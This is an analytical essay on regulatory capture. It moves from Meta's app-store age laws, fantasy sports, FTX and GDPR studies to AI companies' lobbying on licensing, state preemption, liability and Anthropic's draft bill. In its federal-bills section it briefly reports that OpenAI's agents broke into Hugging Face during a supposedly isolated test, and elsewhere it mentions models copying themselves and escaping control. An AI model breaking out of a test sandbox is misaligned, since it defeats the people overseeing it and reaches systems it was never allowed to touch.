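The Texas law came into force on 4 June 2026, after an appeals court lifted a six-month block. When a Texan opens an account, the app store must check whether they are an adult and, if not, which of three younger age groups they belong to. A minor's account must be linked to a parent or guardian, who must approve every download and purchase. Stanciuc (2026), in *Supreme Court won't block Texas app-store age check*, reports that the Supreme Court let the law stand in July while the lawsuits against it continue.

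Meta makes a decent argument for having app stores check ages. A teenager with 20 apps might otherwise have to prove their age 20 times, and each company would hold sensitive documents that hackers could steal. Small companies are often the least able to protect them. A parent who sets up a phone already tells Apple or Google the child's age, so the store could do the check once and pass on the result. This would save money for small developers as well as for Meta.

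An opinion article in Deseret News (2025) criticized the result as a set of expensive verification systems "that Meta's competitors must build and pay for", while Meta faced no accountability. Google does compete with Meta, since it owns YouTube. Apple doesn't run a big social network, but it controls how Meta reaches iPhone users. Meta estimated that Apple's 2021 privacy changes, which required apps to ask before tracking people, would cost it about $10 billion in 2022.

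The second part goes too far, because the Texas law also gives developers duties. Tech Times' *Texas App Store Age Verification Active* (2026) reports that they must connect their apps to four of Apple's software tools or risk a $10,000 penalty. Meta can do that easily, but for someone who makes a calculator app alone, it is a fixed cost with no obvious benefit to children. Receiving age information can also create new legal duties, since federal privacy law has special rules for companies that know a user is under 13. *ACT Submission for SJC Online Safety Hearing*, from ACT | The App Association, a trade group that receives funding from Apple, makes this point and warns of "significant legal and operational risks" for developers. Apple and Google can easily afford the checks, but a company that wanted to open a third app store would have to build them too.

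Meta did a lot to bring about these laws. Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that Meta was helping to fund the Digital Childhood Alliance, a coalition of conservative groups. Pixel Envy's *Lobbying Firms Funded by Apple and Meta Are Duelling on Age Verification* quotes the report and adds that the coalition wrote the model for the App Store Accountability Act. In Bruce Yandle's terms, Meta was the bootlegger, helping to fund the Baptists. In Alabama, Meta's director of youth safety policy testified for the bill, and Meta, X and Snap sent legislators a joint letter supporting it (Everett, 2026, *Apple and Google’s trade group sued Marshall over Meta-backed app store law*).

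But Alabama's legislature passed the bill unanimously, and Meta cites polls in which 85 percent of American parents support the idea. Legislators may well have wanted the law anyway. To show capture, a critic would have to show that another arrangement would serve the public better. One candidate is California's version, which makes the phone's operating system ask for the user's age and pass it on, but doesn't require proof of age or a parent's approval of every download. That is cheaper and more private, but easier for a child to get around.

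Apple and Google have also lobbied in their own interest. *Apple, Google lobby lawmakers to remove liability from draft online safety bills* (McConvey, 2026) describes a widening split within Silicon Valley over who should be responsible for checking ages. In October 2026, a trade group that includes both companies sued to block Alabama's law, which the group says "imposes a broad censorship regime".

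Meta also dropped its opposition to the Kids Online Safety Act, a federal bill that would give platforms more responsibility for protecting minors. It did so in June 2026, after reports that the White House would package the bill with the federal version of the app-store law and with preemption of state AI laws. Meta had lobbied for both measures, according to *Statement* (2026) by Fight for the Future, a digital-rights group that opposes the bill. If the timing reflects a bargain, Meta's support was strategic and could disappear if the package fails. Congress had not passed the online safety bills by late August, according to Roll Call's *Kids law needed beyond Meta settlement, backers say* (2026).

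### Paying states to regulate competitors

In August 2026 Meta settled lawsuits by almost all the states over harm to children, on unusual terms that make part of its payment depend on competitors. Meta (2026) puts the total at about $18 billion over ten years, and AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) explains that this includes a separate deal with Texas. Meta will pay about $5.3 billion of the total only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar limits for teenagers and pay matching sums, a condition also reported in *Don't praise Meta 'for what the court orders them to do'* (Gioino, 2026). *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) adds that the settlement mentions Snap and requires competitors to accept "substantively equivalent obligations".

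Meta will limit teenagers to two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram unless a parent allows more, and will block most features from midnight to 6 am. If its competitors join, the limit will drop to one hour per app and the block will run from 10 pm to 7 am.

Meta argues for the condition by saying that teenagers who reach the limit on one app just open another. If a limit on Instagram cuts a teenager's time there by 60 minutes and 45 of those minutes go to TikTok, Meta loses an hour of attention and the teenager gets only 15 minutes back. With a limit on both apps, the teenager gets more time back and Meta loses less to its competitor. A common rule can therefore benefit both children and Meta.

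The payment is harder to defend. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, calls it a bounty and has found no precedent for it. She calculates that the participating attorneys general receive $235 million each on average, which could rise to $333 million if Meta's competitors accept terms like Meta's. A state deciding what to demand from TikTok therefore has a financial reason to ignore other terms that might suit TikTok better.

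TikTok's settlement with Alabama, a month later, may be worse. Alabama gets $116.2 million at once and another $183.8 million if enough other states settle with TikTok. Keller finds TikTok's promises fairly weak compared with Meta's, so the second payment rewards Alabama for spreading a weaker standard. She also points out that neither deal gave the public a chance to object, as a bill in a legislature would have.

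Neither settlement puts obligations on small companies. Small apps might gain some teenage users, as Meta says happened in Australia after the country banned social media for under-16s. If Meta's condition is an attempt to raise rivals' costs, it is aimed at some of the richest companies in the world.

### Fantasy sports and the $50,000 fee

In daily fantasy sports, players pay to enter a contest, pick a team of real athletes, and win money if those athletes do well that day. FanDuel launched in 2009 and DraftKings in 2012. A 2006 federal law exempted fantasy sports from its restrictions on online gambling payments, but the lawmakers who wrote it were thinking of season-long leagues among friends, and state gambling laws still applied. Like Uber, the companies grew quickly while it was unclear whether their business was legal, and Barry and Pollman list DraftKings as an example of regulatory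 entrepreneurship.

Doubt about whether the contests were legal became a problem for DraftKings and FanDuel in the autumn of 2015. A DraftKings employee with access to data about players' choices had won $350,000 on FanDuel. An investigation commissioned by DraftKings cleared him, but the story drew attention to an industry with no regulator. Nevada soon told the companies to get gambling licences, and on 10 November New York's attorney general ordered them to stop taking bets from the state's residents. The two companies then lobbied across the country for laws that would declare their contests legal and regulate them.

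Virginia passed the first in March 2016, and both companies welcomed it. Operators had to keep players' money separate from their own, stop employees from entering public contests, and hire an independent auditor every year. These rules protected players against real dangers. Operators also had to pay the state $50,000 to register.

An operator typically kept about 10 percent of entry fees, so it needed $500,000 in entries from Virginians to cover the $50,000 registration fee. Virginia has about 2.6 percent of the American population. A company with national revenue of $100 million could therefore expect to earn about $2.6 million there, and the fee would take about 2 percent of that. A company with national revenue of $1 million could expect about $26,000, roughly half the fee, so it would do better to leave the state. Several small operators did stop accepting players from Virginia. If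 every state had charged the same fee, a national business would have owed $2.5 million in registration fees, in addition to the cost of audits.

Small operators formed their own trade association to fight such fees, and some states listened. Missouri charged $10,000 or 10 percent of an operator's revenue, whichever was less, so a company with revenue of $26,000 would pay $2,600. That makes Virginia's flat fee look unnecessary, since the state could have raised the same money for its new regulator from the two big companies.

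New York's law of August 2016 gave existing companies another advantage. Operators active in the state before 10 November 2015 could restart on temporary permits, while newcomers had to wait for full registration. This let companies that had taken the legal risk return to the market before those that had waited for the law to become clear could enter it.

These laws probably hurt small operators, but they did not create the duopoly. By industry estimates, DraftKings and FanDuel already had more than 90 percent of the market before Virginia acted, mostly because players prefer big contests with big prizes. They tried to merge in 2016 but gave up after the FTC sued to stop them. Their support for Virginia's bill doesn't show that they asked for its $50,000 fee, since a legal market was worth far more to them than the departure of a few tiny competitors. The fee is a plausible case of entry-barrier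 capture in an otherwise useful law.

### FTX and the crypto industry

Crypto companies disagreed much more openly about regulation. In August 2022, Senators Debbie Stabenow and John Boozman introduced the Digital Commodities Consumer Protection Act. It would have required trading platforms for assets such as Bitcoin to register with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a federal regulator, and to keep customers' assets separate from their own. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the crypto exchange FTX, became the bill's best-known supporter in the industry.

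FTX could comply with registration fairly easily, since it was a company with managers, lawyers and a subsidiary that the commission already regulated. Its opponents worried about the effect on decentralised finance, or DeFi, in which people trade through software without a company in the middle. Some of these systems have no operator who could register them, so a badly drafted requirement could amount to a ban. DeFi also competed with FTX for customers.

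Bankman-Fried made the dispute worse in October 2022 by publishing his own proposals for industry standards. He wanted people to be free to write and publish DeFi software, but suggested that anyone who ran a website offering it to ordinary American investors might need a licence. Many people in crypto took this as an attempt to regulate FTX's competitors out of business. He had a respectable argument, though, because an investor who loses money through a misleading website is no better off if the software behind it is decentralised.

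On 6 November Changpeng Zhao, the head of the larger exchange Binance, announced that Binance would sell its holdings of FTX's own token and would not support people who "lobby against other industry players behind their backs". Zhao was not a neutral critic, and there were already doubts about FTX's finances, but his announcement helped set off a rush of withdrawals. FTX went bankrupt five days later with about $8 billion of its customers' money missing. It had secretly passed the money to the trading firm of Bankman-Fried, who was later sentenced to 25 years in prison for fraud.

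After the collapse, Bankman-Fried told the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper that his support for regulation had been mere public relations. His admission is clear evidence of insincerity, but it doesn't help much in judging the bill. FTX's customers needed the bill's requirement to keep their assets separate, though an American law might not have covered FTX's main exchange, which was in the Bahamas. The bill did not pass, so the DeFi provisions were at most attempted capture. The industry later sought favorable rules by spending on elections, mainly through the super PAC Fairshake.

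### What the GDPR did to competition

These cases mostly show what companies wanted. The best measurements of what happened to smaller firms come from studies of the GDPR, because it took effect on a single day, 25 May 2018, and applied to almost every company that handled Europeans' personal data. The law requires companies to have a legal basis, such as consent, for using that data. Fines can reach €20 million or 4 percent of a company's worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

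Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, studied the companies that supply websites with tools for jobs such as advertising and measuring traffic. A news site might use a dozen of these suppliers, many of which collect data about its visitors. The researchers repeatedly recorded which suppliers more than 27,000 popular websites used, before and after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect. Within a week, the number of suppliers per site had fallen by 15 percent for visitors from the EU.

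Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, and concentration rose by 17 percent. The researchers measured it with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all the market shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

where each s is one supplier's share of the market. The index is 1 for a monopoly and close to 0 for a market with many small firms.

A market can become more concentrated even while its biggest firm loses customers. For example, if 800 websites use Google's tool and 200 use a small competitor's, H (the sum of the squared market shares) is 0.8² + 0.2², or 0.68. If 40 sites then drop Google and 80 drop the competitor after a new law, Google has 760 of the remaining 880 customers, or 86 percent, and H rises to 0.76. Despite its larger share, Google may or may not be making more money.

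The increase in concentration came mainly from suppliers that used personal data, and from the growing relative share of companies owned by Google and Facebook. This is consistent with websites trusting big suppliers to obey the law, since a website can be held responsible for what its suppliers do with visitors' data. But by the end of 2018, the number of suppliers and their overall concentration had returned to roughly their starting levels. Concentration stayed higher only among advertising suppliers, which regulators watched most closely.

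The effect on apps seems to have been much larger. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the GDPR caused about a third of available apps to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters.

A third of all apps disappeared, but many of them had hardly any users, so the loss was less serious than it sounds. The fall in new apps may matter more. Developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed, so if half as many people try, the public loses some apps that would have become popular. Janssen and colleagues included this uncertainty in a model of how people choose apps and how developers decide whether to enter the market, and estimated that the law reduced the benefit users get from apps by about a third in the long run.

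That estimate needs some caution because nearly all apps were available in Europe, so the researchers had to rely largely on comparing the periods before and after the law, and Google was changing its own rules for developers around the same time. Their measure of users' benefit also leaves out the value of privacy, which the law was meant to protect, so it may overstate the loss of apps that survived only by selling their users' locations.

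### Does compliance cost more for small firms?

Fixed compliance costs are one reason a privacy law might hurt small companies more than large ones, and the need to get users' consent may be another. Campbell, Goldfarb and Tucker (2015) pointed out in *Privacy Regulation and Market Structure* that asking for consent takes users' time and trust. People may click "agree" once for a company whose services they use all day, but not bother for a small site they have never heard of. The small site is then at a disadvantage even if it has no legal costs.

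*Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022) compared companies in industries that sold a lot to Europe with companies less exposed to that market. The GDPR reduced exposed companies' profits by about 8 percent and their sales by about 2 percent. Small technology companies lost almost twice as much profit as the average, while large technology companies showed no significant loss. This supports the claim that the law hurt small companies more. It does not show that the largest companies made extra money, and without that they would have no reason to lobby for such a law.

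In *The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry*, Aridor, Che and Salz (2023) used records from a company that collected data for many online travel sites. After the GDPR, the company could observe 12.5 percent fewer consumers. But the remaining consumers were easier to follow over time, probably because people who used to delete their tracking files had now opted out altogether. Advertisers paid more for each remaining consumer, which made up for part of the loss.

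Findings on regulation in general are also mixed. In *Regulatory Costs and Market Power*, Singla (2023) used machine learning to estimate compliance costs from American government documents. When these costs rose, small firms lost sales, workers and profits, while large firms gained them. Singla attributes 31 to 37 percent of the rise in market power in recent decades to regulatory costs. He also found, from what companies told regulators, that large firms opposed new rules in general but supported those that hurt small firms.

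Goldschlag and Tabarrok (2018), in *Is Regulation to Blame for the Decline in American Entrepreneurship?*, reached a less worrying conclusion. They measured each industry's federal regulation by counting words such as "shall" and "must" in the rules that applied to it. Industries with more regulation did not have a lower rate of new businesses, or a steeper fall in that rate, than industries with less. Both results could be true if rules shift sales towards large firms without stopping people from starting small ones. And if mid-sized firms bear the heaviest burden, as Trebbi and Zhang found, comparing small firms with large ones may miss much of the harm.

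### Effects don't show who wanted the rule

Facebook lobbied against the GDPR and lost. The law then increased Facebook's share of the market for website tools, at least for a while, and concentration in that market rose 17 percent. Within a year, Zuckerberg recommended the law to the rest of the world in a 2019 article. Facebook came to support the law only after it was in force, so it did not obtain the law to hurt its competitors. Once it had paid to comply in Europe, it had less to lose from similar laws elsewhere, much as German carmakers did once they had to fit catalytic converters.

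Meta's part in the app-store laws is well documented, but the Texas law has been in force only since June 2026, so it is too early to know how many small developers will leave the state because of it. If many do, that will be a reason to exempt simple apps such as calculators, whether or not Meta meant to affect small developers.

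## What have AI companies asked governments for since 2023?

OpenAI asked for a licensing requirement less than six months after it released ChatGPT, while it was still losing money. Facebook, by contrast, was fifteen years old and very profitable when Mark Zuckerberg asked for new internet laws. OpenAI has since asked for much looser rules, as have most of the other companies that lobby on AI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has mostly asked for stricter rules, but the federal bill it drafted in 2026 angered many of its usual allies.

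### A licence for powerful models

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new federal agency should license AI models above a certain level of capability and be able to take licences away from companies that broke its safety standards. He suggested testing, for example, whether a model could copy itself and escape onto the internet, and he wanted independent experts to audit the companies. He also said the rules should not hold back small companies and open-source developers.

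Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, backed licences later that month and also proposed licensing the data centres that run the most powerful models. Other companies asked for less. Google told the Commerce Department in June that each existing regulator should handle AI in its own field, with technical help from the government's standards institute, and that a new AI department was unnecessary. In the same consultation, Anthropic proposed that developers register large training runs in advance and let outsiders test their models before release.

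That June, Marc Andreessen attacked the idea of licensing in an essay called *Why AI Will Save the World*. He borrowed Bruce Yandle's story and cast the chief executives who wanted licences as the bootleggers, hoping for a government-protected cartel. Andreessen had money at stake too, since his venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in AI start-ups. So did Meta, which was giving away open-weight models that anyone can download and run. Its chief AI scientist at the time, Yann LeCun, made a similar complaint, accusing the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying against open research.

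Congress never created the agency. On 8 May 2025, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing powerful AI would be "disastrous" for American leadership.

### Narrowing the EU AI Act

OpenAI was asking for lighter rules in Europe before Altman proposed stricter ones in America. The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants. In 2022 some lawmakers wanted to count general-purpose models as high-risk too, because customers can adapt them for almost anything. That September, OpenAI sent EU officials a private paper arguing that GPT-3, then its best-known language model, was not a high-risk system by itself. Time magazine published the paper in June 2023. Microsoft and Google had also lobbied to put the burden on the companies that used a model for something risky.

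OpenAI mostly won this point, because the European Parliament's text of June 2023 did not treat every general-purpose model as high-risk. But the text gave developers of these models separate duties, and the final AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks.

A company could consistently hold both positions. GPT-3 was much weaker than the models Altman wanted to license, and a licence for dangerous models is compatible with light rules for the rest. But a company risks little by supporting a licence that is unlikely to become law. Suppose a licensing law would cost a company $100 million a year and has a 2 percent chance of passing, while a European duty would cost $20 million a year and has an 80 percent chance. The expected annual costs are $2 million and $16 million, so a company that cared only about money would lobby against the European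 duty and could support the licence at little risk. Altman may have been sincere, but a company's requests on a bill that is about to pass are better evidence of what it wants than its support for one that probably won't.

Companies kept lobbying after the Act passed, because the EU still had to write a code of practice explaining how developers of general-purpose models could comply. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) objects that industry helped draft the code and that officials weakened it at each stage, until protections for human rights were optional. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code in 2025. Meta refused, saying that it went beyond the Act.

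Birhane and colleagues also criticise the European Commission for accepting the industry's call to "simplify" the AI Act before it was fully in force. In July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest. Some companies needed more time because the technical standards they were supposed to follow were late, but the delay leaves the public without protections that the legislature had already decided it needed.

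### California's first attempt

In 2024 California's legislature debated SB 1047, a bill on models that cost more than $100 million to train. It required their developers to write safety plans and be able to shut a model down, and it let the state sue them if their carelessness led to a catastrophe.

OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that the federal government should handle threats to national security and that a state law might drive engineers out of California. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, replied that it covered any company doing business in the state, so companies could not avoid it by moving away. Google and Meta also objected. Meta warned that developers would stop releasing open-weight models if they could be liable for how others used them. That worry is reasonable, because a developer can't recall a model that people have downloaded. Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against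 the bill on behalf of start-ups, though few start-ups could spend $100 million on training one model.

Anthropic first asked legislators to give the state less power to punish companies before any harm occurred, and to drop a proposed new state agency. Wiener made many of these changes, which weakened the bill. In August Anthropic came closer than any other company to supporting it, telling the governor, Gavin Newsom, that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed the bill in September, partly because it regulated models based only on their size and cost, not on how people used them.

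Microsoft's position had also changed by then. It had backed licences in May 2023, but in November 2024 its leaders said in a joint statement with Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz that governments should regulate only where the benefits exceed the costs, and should concentrate on misuse.

### One national rule, or none

The Trump administration invited advice on its AI policy in early 2025. In its March response, OpenAI proposed that companies work voluntarily with the government in return for relief from state laws. Google also asked for federal preemption. Andreessen Horowitz wanted Congress to stop states from regulating how developers build models, and to punish harmful uses instead. All three warned about a patchwork of state rules, as Uber once did about city rules.

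The argument is in one way stronger for AI than it was for ride-hailing. A developer usually trains one model and offers it everywhere, so contradictory state rules about training could be even harder to follow than different city rules for drivers. But many state rules don't contradict each other. If one state requires a safety report and another requires a safety report and a whistleblower hotline, a company can do both and comply in both states.

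Anthropic's response asked the government to test models for threats to national security and to tighten export controls on AI chips. It did not ask for preemption.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, as part of a budget bill. Minkin, writing for Issue One, a group that campaigns against money in politics, says the biggest technology companies heavily backed the ban. Eight of them spent $36 million on federal lobbying on all subjects in the first half of 2025. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed the ban, arguing that it would leave the country without state or federal rules. The Senate removed it from the bill by 99 votes to 1.

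That autumn California passed SB 53, a milder successor to SB 1047. It requires big developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. OpenAI asked Newsom to count a company as compliant if it had signed the European code or a testing agreement with the federal government. Andreessen Horowitz and trade groups whose members include Google and Meta opposed the bill.

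New York's RAISE Act had a similar history. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark criticised the version the legislature passed in June 2025 as too broad. In December, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law and cut the maximum fine from $30 million to $3 million. OpenAI and Anthropic then welcomed it, while asking for a federal law. Andreessen Horowitz remained opposed.

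President Trump had signed an executive order against state AI laws about a week earlier. Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories* counts it among the industry's biggest wins and says it imposed a moratorium on AI regulation. That is an overstatement, because an executive order can't repeal a state's law. The order set up a task force to challenge such laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal money from states that had them. This could still discourage states from passing new laws, especially small states that can't easily afford a lawsuit.

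A few days before the order, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that train AI models, warned in Washington that state-by-state regulation would bring the industry to a halt. By July 2026, the industry's main demand ahead of the congressional elections was a single national framework, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026).

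A national framework can be strict or weak, so a company's request for one is little evidence of its position on safety. The provisions it wants in the federal law are better evidence, but in 2025 supporters of preemption mostly said little about them.

### Chips, Chinese models and copyright

AI companies have often asked for stricter rules on China, usually rules that would apply to others. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open-weight model that came close to OpenAI's best at a much lower price. In its March submission, OpenAI called DeepSeek state-controlled and proposed that the United States and its allies ban Chinese models that violate users' privacy or create security risks.

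The security argument is strongest for DeepSeek's own app, which sends users' questions to China. It is weaker for a downloaded copy of the model that an American company runs on its own computers, since no data has to leave those computers. That copy could still have hidden flaws, but it is also the product that competes most directly with OpenAI's paid service. A rule that banned the app and required tests of the downloaded model would address most of the risk.

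American developers also want action against distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. OpenAI complained about DeepSeek to a House committee in February 2026. The same month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using thousands of fake accounts to copy Claude's abilities, and called for a joint response from industry and government. There is a safety reason for such action, because a copied model may lack the original's safeguards, but it would also protect the companies from much cheaper competitors.

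Both companies say that China's supply of chips matters here, but the industry is openly divided over chip exports. Anthropic has repeatedly asked for tighter export controls. Nvidia attacked new limits in January 2025, saying they would weaken America's lead, and Google told the White House that some of the controls burdened American cloud companies too heavily. Each company's position suits its business, since Nvidia sells chips abroad and Anthropic competes with developers who want to buy them.

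AI companies behaved most like Uber over copyright. They trained models on books, articles and pictures without asking the owners, when it was unclear whether the law allowed this. OpenAI then told a British parliamentary committee that nobody could train today's leading models without copyrighted material. In March 2025 OpenAI and Google asked the White House to protect such training, and OpenAI warned that America would otherwise lose the AI race to China. This is what Barry and Pollman call regulatory entrepreneurship, because the companies built the product first and their business depended on winning the legal argument afterwards. The same companies object when a competitor trains on answers from their models, although they can fairly say that using fake accounts to collect those answers breaks a contract.

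### Who pays after a disaster

The threat of lawsuits can make a company careful even where no regulator exists, so limiting liability can weaken safety as much as repealing a rule. OpenAI's March 2025 proposal included liability protection for companies that worked with the government. Google argued that developers often can't see how customers use a model and so should not be responsible when customers misuse it.

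In April 2026 Wired reported that OpenAI supported an Illinois bill that would protect AI developers from liability for disasters, such as those causing 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The protection would apply if the developer had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed the bill.

Suppose a $20 million test would reduce the chance of a $1 billion disaster from 5 percent to 1 percent. The test would prevent $40 million in expected damage, so a company liable for the disaster should run it. With the Illinois protection, a company that had merely been negligent would save $20 million by skipping the test. Victims would be relying on the company's concern for its reputation and the possibility that a court would call skipping the test reckless.

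### Federal bills and the summer of 2026

Congress began to write the missing federal rules in 2026. In June, House members Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would override state laws on AI development for three years. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the 269-page draft would also require OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind to be audited twice a year. Labour unions and consumer groups objected. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

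A series of security incidents followed. The evaluator METR reported in August that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during a supposedly isolated test in July. By September senators were negotiating over a stricter bill. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), it would impose a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, while still overriding state laws.

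On 29 September six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump, promising internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino (2026), *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The promises are voluntary, like those seven companies made to President Biden in July 2023. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the bargain as "police yourselves". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia at the meeting, and reports that the administration was considering making the accord binding. Zuckerberg stressed at the meeting that the public needed confidence in the technology. An accord may increase that confidence even if it changes little about what the companies do, which is a reason to want an enforceable one.

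### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic had been promoting its own plan, the Advanced AI Framework, since June. In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill based on it, which the company had shown to congressional offices.

A draft AI safety bill that Anthropic reportedly pitched to Congress would require developers to undergo regular evaluations by independent experts registered with the Commerce Department. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report such a risk. Rijo's *Draft bill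 tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (2026) says a court could then halt the model for 45 days, and that the bill used a compute threshold of 10^25 operations and a revenue test of $500 million. The bill would also override some state laws.

The word "imminent" could exclude serious risks. Suppose evaluators find that a model would raise the yearly chance of a deadly engineered epidemic from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. Most people would want to stop its release, but if nobody is known to be planning an attack, the developer's lawyers could argue that the risk is not imminent.

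The developer may also choose and pay its evaluator, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The developer therefore can't offer a bonus for a good report, but it can hire someone else after a bad one, and an evaluator with one large client would probably keep that in mind. The government could avoid this by assigning evaluators to companies and charging the companies a fee.

In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) calls Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act. He argues that the draft might even make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now, and he thinks it shows Anthropic putting its business interests ahead of its concern for safety.

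Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered that congressional offices had wanted to see the company's ideas written as a bill, and that the draft left out some things the company would like in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes this reply and accepts that a draft needn't be a company's ideal, but objects that it still shows legislators what the company would settle for. He has a point, because a legislator who sees that the most safety-minded developer would accept a narrow blocking power has less reason to fight for a broad one.

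Anthropic soon promised changes to its leaked AI safety bill (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). In December, Amodei said that he had not read the text and that his team had gone beyond its task (EconoTimes, *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*, 2026). His statement makes it less likely that he planned this deliberately, but it is weak evidence about the company's interests, since the people who wrote the draft worked for Anthropic.

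The draft is stricter than current federal law, which requires no evaluations, but looks weaker than the Senate's September proposal. Vormedal and Meckling would call it strategic support if Anthropic wanted a mild law mainly to head off a stricter one. The company may also have thought that a mild law was all Congress would pass. No legislature has adopted the draft, so it is at most attempted corrosive capture, and outsiders noticed in time to object.

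### The requests side by side

The table lists the main requests of the seven companies. "Loosen" includes requests to stop a new rule.

| Company | Date | Request | Main reason given | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2022 | Don't treat general-purpose models as high-risk in the EU | Risk depends on use | Loosen |
| OpenAI | May 2023 | License the most powerful models | Safety | Tighten |
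| OpenAI | March 2025 | Override state laws | Innovation, China | Loosen |
| OpenAI | March 2025 | Ban some Chinese models | Security | Tighten for rivals |
| Anthropic | March 2025 | Government tests, tighter chip exports | National security | Tighten |
| Anthropic | September 2025 | Pass SB 53 | Safety, openness | Tighten |
| Anthropic | Autumn 2026 | Evaluations, a narrow blocking power, override some state laws | Safety | Mixed |
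| Google | June 2023 | Use existing regulators, no AI department | Expertise in each field | Loosen |
| Google | March 2025 | Override state laws, ease some export controls | Competitiveness | Loosen |
| Meta | 2024 | Reject SB 1047 | Open-weight models | Loosen |
| Microsoft | May 2023 | License powerful models and data centres | Safety | Tighten |
| Microsoft | November 2024 | Regulate misuse, and only if benefits exceed costs | Start-ups | Loosen |
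| Nvidia | January 2025 | Drop new limits on chip exports | America's lead | Loosen |
| Nvidia | December 2025 | No state-by-state rules | Speed, national security | Loosen |
| Andreessen Horowitz | 2024 | Reject SB 1047 | Start-ups | Loosen |
| Andreessen Horowitz | March 2025 | Override state rules on building models | Start-ups | Loosen |

Companies usually cited safety as a reason to tighten rules, and innovation or competition with China as a reason to loosen them. Birhane and colleagues found something similar in 100 news articles, where they identified 249 examples of what they consider ways of capturing regulation. The most common justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, is red tape, and should be reduced in the national interest.

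Their count is limited evidence of capture. It includes lobbying and private meetings, which can also lead to good policy, and they say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. But it suggests that critics who worry only about safety-framed lobbying overlook most of what AI companies do to influence policy.

### What the companies spent

AI developers hardly lobbied the federal government before 2023. OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere together spent $610,000 in 2023 and $2.71 million in 2024, according to TechCrunch (2025). The table shows federal lobbying spending in millions of dollars, with some 2024 figures calculated from the growth Issue One reports.

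| Company | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | about 24 | 26.3 | 13.1 |
| Alphabet (Google) | about 15 | 16.6 | about 6.5 (Google only) |
| Microsoft | about 10 | 10.1 | about 5 |
| Nvidia | 0.6 | 5.0 | 1.25 (April to June only) |
| Anthropic | 0.7 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| OpenAI | 1.8 | 3.0 | 2.2 |

The 2025 figures for Anthropic come from Quartz (2026). Those for the first half of 2026 come from digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which relays the Financial Times; Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026); and Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026).

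OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about eleven times as much on lobbying in 2025 as in 2023, but both still spend far less than Meta, which spent another $5.9 million between July and September 2026 (Gold 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). In the first half of 2026, the Uber-backed group that lobbied New York State over insurance law spent more than twice what OpenAI and Anthropic together spent lobbying the federal government.

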